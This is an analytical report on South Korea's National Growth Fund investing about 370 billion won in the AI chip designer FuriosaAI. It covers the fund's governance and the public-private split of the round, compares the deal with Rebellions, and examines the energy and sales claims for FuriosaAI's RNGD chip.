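Accounts of the FuriosaAI decision differ slightly from that description. Digital Today and The Asia Business Daily both say the "investment review committee", which sounds like the lower of the two bodies, approved the investment on 28 May. Asia Economy reported that the FSC attributed the Rebellions investment in March to the fund management committee. The difference may come from translation. The May decision still looks final, because the FSC immediately added it to the running total.

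The government's March 2025 proposal gave the fund management committee seven members. A National Assembly committee would recommend two. The finance minister, the industry minister, the FSC chairman and the head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry would recommend one each, and KDB's chairman would nominate one of the bank's employees. If the government kept that design, the two ministers, the FSC and KDB choose four of the seven members, a majority.

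KDB had competing interests in the FuriosaAI deal. It manages the fund that became the largest investor in the round, and it already owned FuriosaAI shares, whose paper value would rise if the new shares were priced higher. KDB also invested another 30 billion won of its own at the same time, which gave it some reason to want a lower price, but it had invested at least that much before. The best protection against an inflated price was that outside investors had to buy in as well. The independence of those investors is therefore important, though none of this shows that KDB pushed the price up.

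In July the FSC promised to set up two more committees in September, one to manage risk and one to oversee investments after the fund makes them. The FSC said it wanted the programme's decisions to be as objective and transparent as those of the National Pension Service, the country's public pension fund. The FuriosaAI investment was approved too early for the risk committee to play a part, but the other committee could still monitor the stake.

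### How the deal came together

FuriosaAI had attracted political attention before the National Growth Fund existed. Lee Jae-myung visited its offices on 14 April 2025 while campaigning for the presidency, three weeks after the company turned down Meta. He said the company gave the public hope in AI. When the Industrial Bank of Korea joined the bridge round that July, a bank official called FuriosaAI a symbol of technological self-reliance for having refused American buyers, Wowtale reported. The following February, the industry minister held a meeting at FuriosaAI's offices on the growth of AI chip companies.

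The National Growth Fund invested in Rebellions first. A person in the financial sector told Asia Economy that this was largely because Rebellions had finished negotiating with private investors sooner, not because of its technology. That explanation fits the fund's rule for direct investments, under which it considers only companies that have already secured enough private money and pays out after private investors have committed. Officials therefore do not have to rank the country's chip designers, since a company's turn depends partly on how quickly it can persuade other investors.

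By 21 April 2026 FuriosaAI seemed to have met that condition. Asia Economy reported that the company had confirmed its 400 billion won of demand from domestic private investors and was entering the final stage of the round. The fund and KDB were then expected to invest about 300 billion won, which would have made up 43% of the total. The authorities cautioned that they had not settled the amount.

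On 12 May, while the fund was still considering the investment, the FSC chairman, Lee Eog-weon, toured FuriosaAI and met executives from several AI companies there. FuriosaAI demonstrated RNGD and presented its fundraising plans. Lee told the meeting that South Korea depended heavily on foreign GPUs and on AI models from big technology companies. In Lee's view, the country needed its own computing infrastructure, data and models for "AI sovereignty and industrial security".

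The committee met sixteen days later and approved the plan for 400 billion won of policy money, about 100 billion more than the April reports had suggested, with private investors to match it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the visit affected the decision, but the regulator overseeing the fund had publicly shown support for an applicant before the vote.

The committee said it wanted to keep FuriosaAI from running out of money between the start of mass production, which had already begun, and large-scale sales. An FSC official added that the company had its own strengths in chip design and could compete on the world market. Funding a company through this period is a wider use of direct investment than the FSC had described in September 2025, when its examples were new companies, production facilities and mergers. FuriosaAI owns no production facility, so much of the money for "mass production"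 will go to suppliers such as TSMC.

FuriosaAI had not received all the private money when the investment was approved. Digital Today reported in May that the company was still raising it, and three weeks later Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) still described the private 400 billion won as yet to come. So the demand "confirmed" in April must have consisted of expressions of interest or conditional promises. The fund could still protect itself by withholding payment until private investors had signed.

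Payments for the new shares began in July, and Eximbank joined before the round closed. In December 2025, the National Assembly had passed the amendment that made this possible, mainly to help the bank invest abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export-Import Bank of Korea Act Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*. FuriosaAI announced the close of the round at the end of October, five months after the committee's decision.

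### Who filled the private half?

The round met the May plan's target of 400 billion won from private investors only if KDB Capital and UAMCO, which have links to state banks, count as private. The split between public and private money depends partly on KDB Capital's contribution, which is undisclosed. If KDB Capital invested 30 billion won, the same as its parent, and both it and UAMCO, which invested roughly 40 billion, count as public, private investors would have supplied about 330 billion won and public investors about 490 billion, well short of equal matching. If UAMCO counts as private, the figures would be about 370 billion and 450 billion.

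Private investment makes public money go further and gives the government some assurance that people risking their own money find the price reasonable. Money from a KDB subsidiary does little of either, because the state ultimately owns it. Earlier private shareholders such as Naver and DSC Investment do add private money, but a high price for the new shares also raises the paper value of the shares they already own. Their willingness to pay that price is therefore weaker evidence that it was fair.

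The roughly 145 billion won from foreign investors is better evidence. The largest of these investors was Infinitum, an American firm that had led a large investment in Groq, a US designer of inference chips, and so had already looked closely at this kind of business. ZDNet Korea also named Cisco Investments, Neoport Holdings of Abu Dhabi and QUDA Capital Partners, a Singapore firm whose head used to work at Nvidia. South Korea's financial regulator has far less influence over these firms than over the country's banks, and most of them had no earlier stake in FuriosaAI to protect.

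Even so, the private investors knew by the time the round closed that the state had promised about half the money, which made FuriosaAI less likely to run out of cash before RNGD sold in quantity. The FSC openly intends public money to attract private investors in this way. Their participation in this round suggests that they found the price acceptable with the state investing alongside them, but they might not have paid it otherwise.

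## How does the stake fit South Korea's plan for alternatives to Nvidia?

The National Growth Fund has backed two rival chip designers, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, through the K-Nvidia project, the government's programme to fund South Korean AI chip companies as alternatives to Nvidia. The government is still helping companies buy GPUs. In November 2026, four weeks after FuriosaAI announced the close of its round, the fund agreed to put 1.2 trillion won, more than three times what it invested in FuriosaAI, into a Hyundai company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs.

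### From a campaign video to the K-Nvidia project

In March 2025, six weeks before he visited FuriosaAI, Lee Jae-myung discussed AI with three experts in a video for the research institute of the Democratic Party, the opposition party he then led. He argued that every citizen could share the gains from AI if the state or a national fund owned part of the businesses that profit from it. If there were a company like Nvidia and the people owned 30% of it, he said, "we might not have to rely so much on taxes", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*.

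He was illustrating a way to share wealth, not proposing to buy into a particular company. The state's stake of about 15% in FuriosaAI is half the share he imagined, and FuriosaAI is tiny compared with Nvidia. At the Series D price, 30% of FuriosaAI would be worth 1.14 trillion won, or about 22,000 won ($17) for each person in South Korea. The company would have to become hundreds of times more valuable to make a real difference to anyone's taxes.

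Lee's visit to FuriosaAI on 14 April was his first official engagement after declaring his candidacy for president. That morning he promised on Facebook to open an "era of 100 trillion won AI investment" and to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Visits Puriosa AI for First Schedule After Candidacy* lists pledges that include AI colleges at regional universities, a national cluster for AI data and a global investment fund, but none to buy shares in chip companies. Shortly before the June election he promised to support low-power NPUs and a domestic AI chip industry. People in the AI sector warned that such a large budget could waste taxpayers' money, and The Asia Business Daily's *[To the New President] 100 Trillion Won for AI Investment?* gave the existing support programme for inference chips as one example.

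Soon after taking office, Lee responded to people who thought South Korea should simply use foreign AI. In Ulsan on 20 June, he said this was like saying Koreans need not farm because Vietnam has plenty of cheap rice, according to Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025). His comparison implies that a domestic supply is worth having even if it costs more, an argument that would apply to chips even if Nvidia's were better value.

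The K-Nvidia project came from the Ministry of Science and ICT. In December 2025 the ministry published a strategy for the AI chip industry, with plans to support cheap, low-power inference chips quickly and to work more slowly toward leading later markets. One of the strategy's tasks, named K-Nvidia, was to support the design and production of domestic AI chips. The ministry proposed this to the FSC, which included it among the National Growth Fund's first seven "megaprojects" the same month, Digital Today reported.

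On 17 March 2026 the ministry, the FSC and KDB met the heads of five chip designers: Rebellions, FuriosaAI, DeepX, Mobilint and HyperAccel. FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon promised 50 trillion won for AI and semiconductors over five years, including about 10 trillion in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Two-Track Strategy* (2026). The chip designers' share is fairly small. The planned rounds for Rebellions and FuriosaAI came to 1.4 trillion won including private money, or 14% of the 2026 figure. Data centres, AI models and large factories draw on the same budget. A month before the meeting, the fund approved support for an AI chip plant that Samsung Electronics is building at Pyeongtaek.

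### What does the government want from a Korean chip?

At the March meeting, officials said that the world depends too heavily on a few AI chip suppliers, and that GPUs' high electricity use and running costs limit the supply of AI services. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Foster 'K-NVIDIA'* reports that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, called this a turning point at which South Korean companies could become world leaders.

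High running costs are a reason to use efficient chips, but not necessarily Korean ones. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq at the end of 2025 and presented a Groq inference chip alongside its new Rubin GPU in March 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목*. A data centre operator that only wants lower electricity bills could soon buy specialised chips from Nvidia.

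Dependence on one supplier is a better reason for a domestic industry. A customer with no alternative has to accept Nvidia's prices and wait its turn. In June 2026 Bae met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and urged him to ensure smooth delivery of the GPUs South Korea had arranged to buy, according to Herald Business' *Computing infrastructure buildout accelerates as two sides discuss physical AI cooperation*. A Korean chip good enough to make the threat of switching believable would give buyers bargaining power, even if most of them still chose Nvidia. A foreign rival such as AMD could serve the same purpose, though.

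Officials also want "sovereign AI", meaning national control of models, chips and computing. At the FSC's May meeting in FuriosaAI's offices, Lee Do-gyu of the science ministry called domestic AI chips and models a core national task, Digital Today reported. Sovereignty requires more than a second supplier, because the chips must keep coming even if a foreign company or government refuses to help.

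The government also hopes for exports. Bae told the March meeting that South Korea needed investment to supply NPUs to the world market. That goal can conflict with sovereignty, because a company trying to win customers abroad wants the best manufacturing partner it can find, while a government worried about supply would prefer a domestic one.

### One champion or several?

A national champion is a company that a government favours over its domestic rivals so that it can compete abroad. Journalists have described both chip designers in similar terms. 최's headline on FuriosaAI used the Korean term for athletes who represent their country, and *Rebellions CEO Sunghyun Park bets Korea’s sovereign AI push will pay off* (Gordon, 2026) presented Rebellions as a government-backed challenger to Nvidia.

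The fund's first three direct investments in AI companies were in Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage, which develops large language models for businesses and government. The table separates the fund's own money from the rest of each round, in billions of won.

| | Rebellions | Upstage | FuriosaAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Inference chips | Language models | Inference chips |
| Date of fund's approval | 26 March 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
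| National Growth Fund's own money | 250 | 100 | 370 |
| State banks | 50 (KDB) | 30 (KDB) | 50 (KDB and Eximbank) |
| Other investors | 340 | 430 | 400 |
| *Whole round* | *640* | *560 (planned)* | *820* |
| Fund's share of the round | 39% | 18% | 45% |
| Post-money valuation | 3,400 | ≈1,860 | 3,800 |
| Fund's implied stake | 7.4% | 5.4% | 9.7% |

The figures for Rebellions come from The Investor and MoneyToday's *Jensen Huang of NVIDIA meets Park Sung-hyun of Rebellion* (2026). Rebellions' round grew from the planned 600 billion won to 640 billion, so the fund's stake is slightly smaller than the 7.6% that the March plan implied. Digital Today reported the breakdown for Upstage and the company's pre-money valuation of about 1.3 trillion won.

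Press reports often confuse the size of a funding round with the government's share of it. The Korea Times' *Gov't to inject $380.6 mil. into Korean AI startup Upstage* (2026) attributed the whole 560 billion won to the government, although private investors were to supply more than three quarters of it. *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) compared 560 billion won for Upstage with 250 billion for Rebellions and 800 billion for FuriosaAI. The Upstage and FuriosaAI figures are for the full rounds, but the Rebellions figure covers only the fund's own money. The comparison therefore makes it seem that Upstage received more than twice as much as Rebellions, although the fund gave it less than half as much.

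The table shows two direct competitors with similar support. Both design inference chips for data centres and are worth between 3 and 4 trillion won, and the fund and KDB own shares in each. FuriosaAI received 120 billion won more from the fund, but its round was also larger. The state banks and the fund together supplied 47% of one round and 51% of the other. This looks more like a rule of matching private investors than a decision to favour one company, so "domestic champion" is a misleading description of FuriosaAI, which is one of the two main companies the government is backing.

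It is less clear whether the smaller designers will get the same treatment. The fund said in March that it would approve more K-Nvidia investments, but by the end of May it had bought shares in only two of the five companies at the March meeting. Asia Economy reported that in April people in the market expected three or four more direct investments after Rebellions, in AI chips and other strategic fields. None of the five projects the fund approved on 26 November was for a chip designer. The closest was a 530 billion won loan to Doosan, mainly for a plant making a material used in the boards that chips sit on, according to 도.

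Backing rival companies protects the state against the failure of any one design, and a buyer who can choose between two Korean chips will get a better price. But the companies duplicate each other's work. All five have developed their own software for running AI models on their chips, 권 noted, so a customer who learns to use RNGD can apply little of that knowledge to a Rebellions chip.

They also compete for high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Rebellions has an advantage here. MoneyToday reported, citing Rebellions' audit report, that an American subsidiary of the memory maker SK Hynix can appoint directors to Rebellions' board, as can SK Telecom and KT, two of the country's largest telecoms companies. None of FuriosaAI's named investors makes memory. The government may have paid two companies to expand production when there is not enough memory for both.

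### Takeover talk, and an agreement with Nvidia

Rebellions has already merged once, with Sapeon Korea, SK Telecom's AI chip subsidiary. The takeover talk in August 2026 concerned Nvidia buying Rebellions, not a merger with FuriosaAI. Huang had met Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, at Nvidia's headquarters in California. Bloomberg's sources said the two men had discussed working together and that an investment or even an acquisition was possible, but that the talks were at an early stage. Rebellions confirmed only the meeting, according to MoneyToday.

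The idea was awkward for a programme named after Nvidia, the company it was meant to provide an alternative to. Rebellions' name reflects its intent. One of its founders recalled Huang asking whom they were rebelling against, and said they laughed and answered that in the end it was Nvidia. But Park had never promised to drive Nvidia out of the market. In January 2025 he said that Nvidia would probably keep its hold on training and that Rebellions aimed to lead the companies outside Nvidia's camp.

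A technical partnership followed on 9 November, when Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding to connect Nvidia's GPUs and Rebellions' NPUs in SK Telecom's data centres (The Korea Times, *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI*, 2026). They will use NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies fit their processors into Nvidia's server systems. The GPUs could then handle the heaviest calculations and the NPUs some of the inference. Such a memorandum usually doesn't commit anyone to buying a particular number of chips.

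NVIDIA (2026) described the project as advancing South Korea's sovereign AI infrastructure, and the science ministry welcomed it as a way to find new uses and foreign customers for domestic chips. The ministry's view is plausible, because experience of running beside Nvidia's GPUs would help Rebellions sell to large American data centres. The claim about sovereignty is more doubtful, because every chip Rebellions sells this way would depend on a connection that Nvidia controls. The state had bought into Rebellions eight months earlier as an alternative to Nvidia, and the company was now also preparing to sell chips as accessories to Nvidia's systems.

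FuriosaAI is not a party to the agreement. If the government wants at least one company that could supply complete inference systems without Nvidia, the agreement makes its stake in FuriosaAI more important.

Kwon also pointed to a way the government might block a foreign takeover without relying on its shares. A foreign buyer of Rebellions might need the industry ministry's approval if the company's designs count as a "national core technology" or a "national advanced strategic technology". The same would apply to FuriosaAI if its designs qualify. The government could then block another bid like Meta's even with only 15% of the votes and no veto in its investment contract.

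### Where are the chips made?

When the fund invested in Rebellions, the FSC praised the company for both designing its chips and having them made in South Korea, Digital Today reported. For a chip this advanced, the domestic choice of contract manufacturer, or foundry, is Samsung Electronics.

FuriosaAI does not fit that description, because TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan and is due to make the next ones too. The fund invested anyway, so it evidently prefers domestic manufacturing but does not require it.

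TSMC makes RNGD in Taiwan, which considerably weakens the sovereignty argument, because Nvidia also relies on TSMC for its most advanced chips. If a blockade or an earthquake stopped shipments from Taiwan, South Korea would lose its supply of both new Nvidia GPUs and new RNGD chips. FuriosaAI is useful if TSMC keeps working but Nvidia raises its prices or serves larger customers first. FuriosaAI would also help if the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's GPUs, although Washington might then be able to pressure Broadcom, FuriosaAI's American partner on the next chip.

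TSMC may well be the right choice for exports, because it leads the industry in advanced manufacturing and a startup asking customers to leave Nvidia would be at a disadvantage with a weaker process. But in March KDB's chairman, Park Sang-jin, promised to support the whole domestic supply chain, from chip designers to foundries and packaging. FuriosaAI's orders from TSMC don't help Korean foundries, though its memory purchases could help Samsung or SK Hynix, two of the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory.

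Owning shares in both designers reduces the risk of depending on one manufacturer. If Samsung has trouble making Rebellions' chips, TSMC can still make FuriosaAI's, and vice versa.

### Who will buy the chips?

The government has been more specific about financing chip designers than about finding them customers. At a debate in the National Assembly on 10 September 2026, Rebellions' Park said the most important thing was to test chips on real traffic over a long period. Data centre operators are reluctant to rely on a chip that has not run for months without trouble, and a startup cannot show that until an operator takes the risk. A state programme can help by paying for the trial or providing the data centre.

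One such programme involves AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. On 29 July Bae and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, signed an agreement to test systems that combine AMD's processors with Korean NPUs. According to 권, the aim is to check whether chips and software from different companies work together in real services. If they do, customers could add a few NPUs to a GPU system instead of replacing it, which would make a first NPU sale easier.

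The industry ministry has also promised more support for research, trials and mass production, so that manufacturers can start using chips from Korean designers in their factories. This support may help makers of small chips for cameras and robots more than FuriosaAI, which sells server cards.

The obvious large customer is the National AI Computing Centre, which the government and private companies are building together in Haenam, in the far south-west. It will cost about 2.5 trillion won and have 15,000 advanced AI chips. The FSC expects it to reduce dependence on foreign GPUs in the medium to long term. But when the fund approved its investment in April, Digital Today reported that the chips would include both GPUs and NPUs and gave no minimum share for either.

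How much the centre helps could depend on the unstated share of NPUs among its chips. If a tenth were NPUs, up to five companies would share an order for 1,500, fewer than the 4,000 units in FuriosaAI's first delivery of RNGD. If half were NPUs, the order would be for 7,500, enough to matter to all of them.

The centre's financing gives its managers a reason to be cautious. Private investors are supplying 284 billion of its 400 billion won in share capital, or 71%. The government is putting in 80 billion won from its budget through KDB, and the National Growth Fund's public half is adding only 18 billion. The private owners will want tenants, who will often ask for GPUs because their software already runs on them. Without a quota or a subsidy, the centre could easily fill most of its space with Nvidia's products.

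The fund could use its own loans and investments to create demand for Korean chips. At the meeting where it approved the FuriosaAI investment, the committee also approved 500 billion won for two data centres that the games company Smilegate is building near Seoul. The Asia Business Daily reported that these should reduce reliance on data centres owned by foreign technology companies. Neither it nor Digital Today mentioned a requirement that Smilegate install Korean chips. Adding one to future deals would cost the fund little directly, but the borrower would bear the risk of using an unproven chip and might reasonably ask for a cheaper loan in return.

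The help the government has announced so far is mostly trials and financing for data centres that might choose Korean chips. These can give FuriosaAI a chance to prove itself, but a commitment to buy would help more, because FuriosaAI could show it to memory suppliers and chip manufacturers when it orders next year's chips.

### Why does the same fund pay for GPUs?

The quantities are much firmer for Nvidia's chips than for FuriosaAI's. Bae said in March 2026 that South Korea had brought in 260,000 Nvidia GPUs the year before, though in June he was still pressing Huang to deliver them. That total includes private purchases, with Hyundai Motor Group planning to use 50,000 GPUs and Naver 60,000, according to NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*. Even so, the total is 65 times the number of RNGD units in FuriosaAI's first delivery.

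In July 2026, President Lee asked Nvidia's Huang to play an even more central part in South Korea's AI development (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). Nvidia was also planning a large investment in Naver, one of FuriosaAI's three original investors.

The Hyundai company buying the 20,000 GPUs is HMG AI Factory, which will lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other members of the group. 도 did not name the GPUs' maker, but a Hyundai executive said in August that the group was securing all the GPUs it needed through its partnership with Nvidia, according to 설 (2026), in *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보*. Here is the fund's money beside its investment in FuriosaAI, in billions of won:

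| | FuriosaAI | HMG AI Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's purchase of shares | 370 | 216 |
| Fund's loan | none | 1,000 |
| *Fund's total* | *370* | *1,216* |
| Money from others | 450 | 988 |
| *Whole financing* | *820* | *2,204* |

The fund is investing 3.3 times as much in Hyundai's GPUs as in FuriosaAI. If the whole 2.2 trillion won were spent on the GPUs and supporting equipment, each GPU would cost about 110 million won ($83,000), including its share of the equipment. At that price, the FuriosaAI investment would have paid for roughly 3,400 GPUs.

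The comparison exaggerates the government's preference for GPUs, because most of the Hyundai money is a loan. Hyundai and Kia will pay rent for the GPUs, which should cover the repayments, whereas the fund gets its money back from FuriosaAI only if the shares keep their value. Counting only shares, the fund took the larger risk on FuriosaAI. Still, the same public fund is helping to enlarge Nvidia's market in South Korea while it pays for Nvidia's competitors.

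Bae calls this a "two-track" strategy. He thinks the country needs large numbers of GPUs to compete in AI at all, and should meanwhile build up a domestic market for NPUs. This is sensible for training, because FuriosaAI's chips cannot train models. A company that refused to buy GPUs would have to stop developing its own models or rent computers abroad.

The government also sees Hyundai's project as a chance to lead in "physical AI", AI that controls robots, vehicles and machinery. Officials think that no company dominates this young market yet and that South Korea's manufacturing strength should help it compete. They planned to put about 16 trillion won into physical AI and related industries in 2026, about half the National Growth Fund's target for the year, according to 이 (2026), in *AI로 제조업 대전환… 로봇·반도체 등 6개분야에 16兆 푼다 [피지컬AI 투자 속도]*. If the country expects to earn more from physical AI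 than from other kinds of AI, making its carmakers wait for a Korean chip would be an expensive industrial policy.

The two tracks are not entirely separate, however. A company with spare GPUs can use them for inference, so it has less need to buy an NPU. Its engineers also get used to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, and write more programs that depend on it. Each large GPU purchase makes Nvidia's position a little harder to challenge, including in inference, the one market where FuriosaAI competes.

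Hyundai's timetable leaves some room for Korean chips. *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* (송, 2026) reported that the group plans to start building its data centre in Saemangeum, on the west coast, in March 2027 and open it in early 2030. FuriosaAI hopes to sell its third-generation chip from 2028, early enough for Hyundai to consider it for later equipment. But the group mainly wants the centre for training and testing self-driving software and robots, and FuriosaAI could compete only for the part of that work that runs trained models.

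## Can FuriosaAI win business from Nvidia, and what would the state get back?

FuriosaAI has a working chip, RNGD, several well-known South Korean customers and a large planned order in Sweden. But its sales in 2025 were only 5.7 billion won ($4.3 million), according to *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (박, 2026). The tests in which RNGD beats Nvidia's GPUs come from the company and its partners. If new shares dilute the National Growth Fund's stake by 15%, FuriosaAI would have to go public at a valuation of about 4.5 trillion won for the fund to get its 370 billion won back.

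### How does RNGD save energy?

A GPU cuts a large tensor operation into many small matrix multiplications of fixed size. Thousands of small programs called threads share the work, and circuits on the chip continually select which threads run next. The GPU may have to send results to its main memory and fetch them back for a later step, which uses energy.

With RNGD, most of these decisions happen before the model runs. FuriosaAI's compiler takes a whole tensor contraction, divides it among processing units that it can group in different ways, and sets the order of the steps. The hardware then follows this fixed schedule, as Peddie explains. Because the schedule determines when each number will be needed, the compiler can keep more of them on the chip until then.

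The saving can be large because RNGD's on-chip memory is 256 times faster than the high-bandwidth memory beside the chip. The 256 megabytes on the chip supply data at 384 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд* (2026), while the 48 gigabytes beside it supply 1.5 terabytes a second.

But 256 megabytes can hold less than 1% of a 32-gigabyte language model, so the chip still has to fetch nearly all of the model from the slower memory for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. A model that filled the 48 gigabytes would take about 0.032 seconds to read, which limits a single user to about 31 tokens a second. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the model once and produce a token for each of them. GPUs do this too, and Nvidia's software also combines steps to keep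 results on the chip. RNGD's advantage is therefore a matter of degree, and only measurements can show how large it is.

Each RNGD card draws 180 watts and needs only air cooling. FuriosaAI's datasheet gives 3 kilowatts for a server with eight cards, of which the cards account for 1.44 kilowatts. A data centre should therefore expect to supply about 375 watts per card, including the rest of the server.

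### What do the tests show?

LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, ran the most informative test, using RNGD cards in its own data centre. It tested the 7.8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of its language model EXAONE 3.5. FuriosaAI reported that RNGD delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of a "GPU-based solution" and was fast enough for LG's services. Running on four cards and processing one request at a time, the larger model produced 60 tokens a second with a context window of about 4,000 tokens, and 50 with a window of 32,000.

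FuriosaAI did not name the GPU, but it said LG found large energy savings over "previous GPU solutions", which suggests older hardware. The speed of this kind of work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. RNGD reads 8.3 gigabytes a second for each watt the card draws. By Nvidia's specifications, its H100 GPU from 2022 reads about 4.8 and the newer B200 about 8, so the advantage LG measured could be much smaller against the GPUs a customer would buy today.

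It is also unclear how many requests the GPUs were handling at once when LG measured their efficiency. A GPU serving one user leaves much of its computing power idle, so it is more efficient when serving many, as it would in a busy data centre.

FuriosaAI's larger claim is that a rack of RNGD servers produces 3.75 times as many tokens as a GPU rack with the same power limit. The extra gain may come from how servers fit into a rack. Five RNGD servers use exactly 15 kilowatts, the rack's limit. If a GPU server needed 9 kilowatts, only one would fit, leaving 6 kilowatts unused. An advantage of 2.25 times per watt would then become 3.75 times per rack (2.25 × 15/9). A customer whose racks suited GPU servers better would not see that extra gain.

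In a newer comparison, FuriosaAI said in October that RNGD handles as much work per card as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and serves twice as many users per kilowatt. Peddie points out that the company did not disclose the AI model, the number of requests handled together, the numerical precision or the required response time. Peddie advises buyers to treat the figures as a vendor's claims until independent tests confirm them.

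The claim is plausible, because the two cards read their memory at similar speeds and Nvidia's can draw up to 600 watts. A server with eight of Nvidia's cards would need about 6.4 kilowatts if its other parts used as much power as those in FuriosaAI's RNGD server, which needs 3 kilowatts in total. So if the two cards do equal work, "twice as many users" follows from their power ratings. But the RTX Pro 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as RNGD, and is not the GPU that Nvidia sells for running the largest models.

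Nobody outside FuriosaAI and its customers seems to have published a test of RNGD against GPUs. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025), an independent study, tested another inference card, Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, against two Nvidia GPUs and one from AMD. Across 15 open models, it found that the Qualcomm card did well on energy efficiency in most cases. This supports the idea that specialised inference chips can save power, but it is only weak evidence about FuriosaAI's design.

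### Does using less power make it cheaper?

According to 이 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전*, RNGD can cut the cost of running an AI data centre by almost half because it generates more than twice as many tokens from the same power. That would halve the electricity bill, but the hardware usually costs far more than the electricity. If a GPU and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, and electricity costs 180 won per kilowatt-hour, five years of power would cost about 12 million won. Hyundai's purchase, described above, works out at about 110 million won per GPU with its equipment. Halving the electricity bill would save about 5% of the combined cost, so RNGD would also have to be much cheaper to buy for each token it produces.

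Lower power use is worth more to an operator that cannot get a bigger grid connection. Peddie notes that many companies' data centres limit the power to each rack. An air-cooled card that serves more users per kilowatt lets these companies add capacity without a new building or liquid cooling. These customers are a more promising market for FuriosaAI than the largest cloud companies, which design new data centres around whichever chips they choose.

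### The obstacle of Nvidia's software

Developers usually write AI models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. PyTorch turns each operation into a call to a ready-made routine written for the chip. Nvidia and its users have been writing such routines in CUDA since 2007. When researchers publish a model with a new operation, they have probably developed it on Nvidia's GPUs, so it already runs there. Other chipmakers then have to add support for that operation.

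FuriosaAI hopes to do this mostly through automation. FuriosaAI (2026) says its compiler turns PyTorch code into instructions for RNGD, so engineers don't have to write a routine for every operation, and that developers can add new models in "days rather than months". Engineers who need more speed can still program the chip at a lower level. The company also offers a replacement for vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, so customers can keep much of their existing set-up.

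A product manager at LG called the integration "surprisingly straightforward". But LG had announced its plan to evaluate RNGD two years earlier, and engineers from both companies tuned three versions of EXAONE for the chip. A small customer could not expect that much help from FuriosaAI. Peddie thinks wider adoption will depend on documentation, debugging tools and how many models the software supports.

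Switching chips is easier for inference than for training, because an app usually sends a request to a server, gets text back, and works the same whichever chip produced it. FuriosaAI's best customers are companies that run one model in large volumes for months. Companies that try a new model every few weeks have more reason to stay with Nvidia.

### Who is buying RNGD?

LG was FuriosaAI's first major customer, according to TechTarget, and now runs EXAONE on RNGD. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, offers the chip through its cloud. Upstage, a language model developer in which the National Growth Fund also owns shares, uses it to summarise search results on the web portal Daum, 전 reported. In July, 이 described LG and Samsung SDS as having tested the chip successfully but not yet using it, so FuriosaAI made progress before the round closed.

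None of these companies has said how many cards it uses. Naver, which has backed FuriosaAI since its seed round, is not on 전's list of users.

The largest order with a published size is for a data centre in Stockholm. FuriosaAI (2026) says that its American partner I/ONX plans to deploy 1,800 cards there in a first phase, due to open in early 2027, and more than 7,000 in later phases. The companies still had to finish technical tests, connect their software and plan the supply. The Investor's report that FuriosaAI "will supply" more than 8,800 cards is firmer than the company's own account.

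The Stockholm centre will also contain GPUs. At 375 watts each, 8,800 RNGD cards would use 3.3 megawatts, or 22% of the planned 15 megawatts. The project shows how FuriosaAI could take some inference work from Nvidia without replacing it.

FuriosaAI expects to make 20,000 cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. 이 put the 2027 figure at 40,000 to 50,000. Even if Stockholm took all 8,800 cards in 2027, other customers would have to buy more than 31,000 for FuriosaAI to sell its planned output. The company says demand is growing, but its production plan reflects the sales it hopes for rather than orders it has received.

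FuriosaAI's Series D valuation was 667 times its 2025 sales. The ratio was about 100 for Rebellions, which had sales of 32 billion won that year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FuriosaAI, which did not start mass production until January 2026, so its 2026 accounts will be much more informative about the business. The company was still losing money in June, but neither 박 nor 최 gives an amount.

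### Memory, and a chip that may arrive late

RNGD uses high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix. FuriosaAI says it has secured enough memory for 2027, but the memory maker Micron expects the industry-wide shortage to get worse into 2028, Dina reported. FuriosaAI hopes to start selling its third-generation chip in 2028, and each chip needs 12 stacks of newer memory, compared with two stacks in RNGD. At that rate, 80,000 stacks, the number in 40,000 RNGD cards, would supply only about 6,700 of the new chips.

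Even Nvidia may have to settle for less memory. It had planned to give each of its Rubin Ultra GPUs up to a terabyte, but in August it was reportedly testing versions with 192 and 256 gigabytes (권, 2026, *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*). FuriosaAI's planned 576 gigabytes would be more than double the larger of those, if it could buy the memory.

FuriosaAI needs the new chip to compete for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It would fill 21 RNGD cards across three servers, which would have to exchange data for every token. Two of the new chips could hold the same model. Nvidia connects its GPUs with its own fast links, called NVLink, while FuriosaAI plans to connect its chips with Broadcom's Ethernet technology, 이 reported.

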